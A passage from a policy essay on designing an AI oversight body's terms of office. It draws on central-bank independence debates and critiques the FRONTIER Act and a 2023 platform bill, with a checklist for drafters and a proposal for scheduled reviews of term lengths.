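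Parts of this arrangement already existed. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks need the approval of the Board of Governors, whose members the US president appoints. Romer and Romer cite a 1989 study by Susan Belden, which found that the regional presidents tended to favour tighter policy than the governors did. That fits the idea that indirect appointment weakens political pressure, though the presidents differ from the governors in other ways. In New Zealand, under a 1989 law, the finance minister chose the central bank governor from a list that the bank's directors had drawn up. Katz and Miran have since proposed that US state governors choose the directors of the regional Reserve Banks, who would choose the banks' presidents.

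The trustee model would do well on the sudden-jump test. Experts would serve two-year terms, so trustees could replace all of them by mid-2035. If five trustees served staggered ten-year terms, a government in office for four years would still fill only two of their seats. Trustees might also be less likely than full-time members to leave early, because their part-time work would let them keep other jobs.

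Several objections apply with more force to AI than to central banks. The economist Benjamin Friedman, commenting on the proposal, doubted that trustees would improve on the Federal Reserve's long staggered terms. He also expected part-time trustees to have serious conflicts of interest. Katz and Miran give an example from a similar layer of the Federal Reserve. In late 2022 the San Francisco Reserve Bank reportedly avoided removing Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive from its own board because it worried about the signal to markets. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed a few months later. Romer and Romer would accept trustees from the financial industry only if the experts made no regulatory decisions about the trustees' firms. An AI overseer makes such decisions, so this condition would exclude anyone with a stake in a developer.

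Romer and Romer wanted experts to choose the goals of policy as well as the means, because knowledge about the right goals also improves. Friedman objected mainly on democratic grounds, replying that elected politicians should set the goals. This problem is harder for AI because AI policy has no agreed goal. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced models, shows how loose a legal goal can be. Its July text accepts a developer's safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so whoever weighs the two is in practice choosing how much risk the public will bear.

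The BIS points out that a small appointed board may also be no better than politicians at representing the public. It found that most supervisory boards at central banks took no active part in making or reviewing policy, so trustees who judged experts by the quality of their decisions would have more influence than most such boards do.

The proposal also assumes that it is easier to find people who can judge experts than to find the experts. Romer and Romer admit that if the opposite were true, the experts should have more independence and the trustees should face more frequent review. Central bank trustees can at least judge a decision by inflation several years later, but AI trustees would often have no similar measure, since the result of a good decision may be that no accident happens.

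Short terms also give developers more chance to influence the experts, because more of the experts would be looking for their next job at any time. The divided body therefore seems safer when the overseer gives orders to companies. Trustees would fit better at a testing institute without binding powers, where outdated knowledge is a bigger danger than pressure from developers. They could choose its director and chief scientist, and replace either within months if the institute fell behind.

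### A checklist for a draft law

These questions cover the points at which the designs above succeed or fail.

1. Who fills each seat, and could one government fill a majority in four years?
2. Do the first members have unequal terms?
3. Does a replacement serve only the unexpired term?
4. If members can serve again, who decides, and what is the longest the body could go without a newcomer?
5. Who can dismiss a member, on what grounds, and after what procedure?
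6. How long can a member stay after a term ends, and how many members must be present for the body to act?
7. Would the design still work if most members left after five years?
8. Do the members who vote have to answer technical advice in public?
9. Does the body have its own budget, and can it pay technical staff more than its members earn?
10. What must members declare or sell when they join, and how long must they wait before working for a developer?
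11. When will someone review these rules?

The 2023 platform bill does well on several of these. A replacement commissioner would serve only the unexpired term, three commissioners would make a quorum, and none could own shares in a company with a significant interest in the commission's work. But the bill gave all five commissioners five-year terms from the start and staggered only the advisory council. If the Senate had confirmed all five commissioners in the same month, their terms would have ended together. The holdover rule was also uneven. A commissioner who had replaced someone could stay only until the end of the next session of Congress, while one appointed to a full term could stay until a successor arrived.

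The FRONTIER Act is harder to test because it relies on a single official. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious bills on advanced AI before Congress in December. All three would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules and license the outside organisations that check developers' safeguards. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) mentions no term of office or limits on dismissal.

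*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill establishes the office only through one line in its definitions. Its under secretary would not need Senate confirmation, unlike the other under secretaries of commerce. An earlier draft authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the government's existing AI testing centre and let it pay technical experts above the normal scale. The July text had neither provision.

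The most useful changes would be a budget and a term of three or four years, with Senate confirmation each time. The term is preferable to protection from dismissal, which an American court would probably strike down. The July text provides for expert panels to advise on licences, but it lets the under secretary set the procedures for forming them by regulation. An official who chose the experts and their terms could easily end up with agreeable ones. Lawmakers have revised the bill since July and may have closed some of these gaps.

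### Reviewing the terms themselves

Lawmakers already schedule reviews of technical rules. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would review the requirements for developers' safety plans every year and the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers every two years. The platform bill set a five-year limit for reviewing its codes. Rules on terms of office deserve a review too, because drafters are choosing them with very little evidence.

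Romer and Romer's case against fixed rules for monetary policy also applies to fixed terms of office. They argue that a rule written in the 1920s might have expanded the money supply during booms, one from the 1950s or 1960s might have aimed for low unemployment, and one from the 1970s might have required steady growth in a particular measure of money. Keeping any of these rules as knowledge improved would have been harmful. Similarly, a ten-year term that lawmakers choose in 2028 could look like a mistake by 2034.

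A review has to come after some terms have ended. For bodies that open in January 2028, mid-2034 would be a good date. By then the five-year commission would have completed its first full term, three of the divided body's five founding terms would have ended, and its panel would have gone through two full rounds of appointments. On the 14-year board, only three of the seven founding terms would have ended, which is another drawback of very long terms.

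From its first day, the body should record when each member joined and left, how long seats stayed empty, and where former members went to work. It should also record how often the deciding members rejected the panel's advice and whether the panel later proved right. Keeping these records takes almost no effort, but reconstructing them years later is very hard.

The law must also settle what happens if the legislature does nothing after the review. Powers that lawmakers may regret granting should lapse unless lawmakers renew them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for only three years. In the FRONTIER Act's July text, a final emergency order against a model would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding of danger. An expiry date is a poor fit for the oversight body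 itself, because opponents could abolish the body by blocking a vote. If lawmakers don't act on a review of terms, the existing terms should continue.

A review also gives a hostile government a scheduled chance to weaken the body. The government could propose the same changes at any other time, but a review might make them look routine. Two rules would limit the damage. People outside both the body and the government should carry out the review, since members have a reason to recommend longer terms and ministers may want shorter ones. Any new term length should apply only to members who join after the change.
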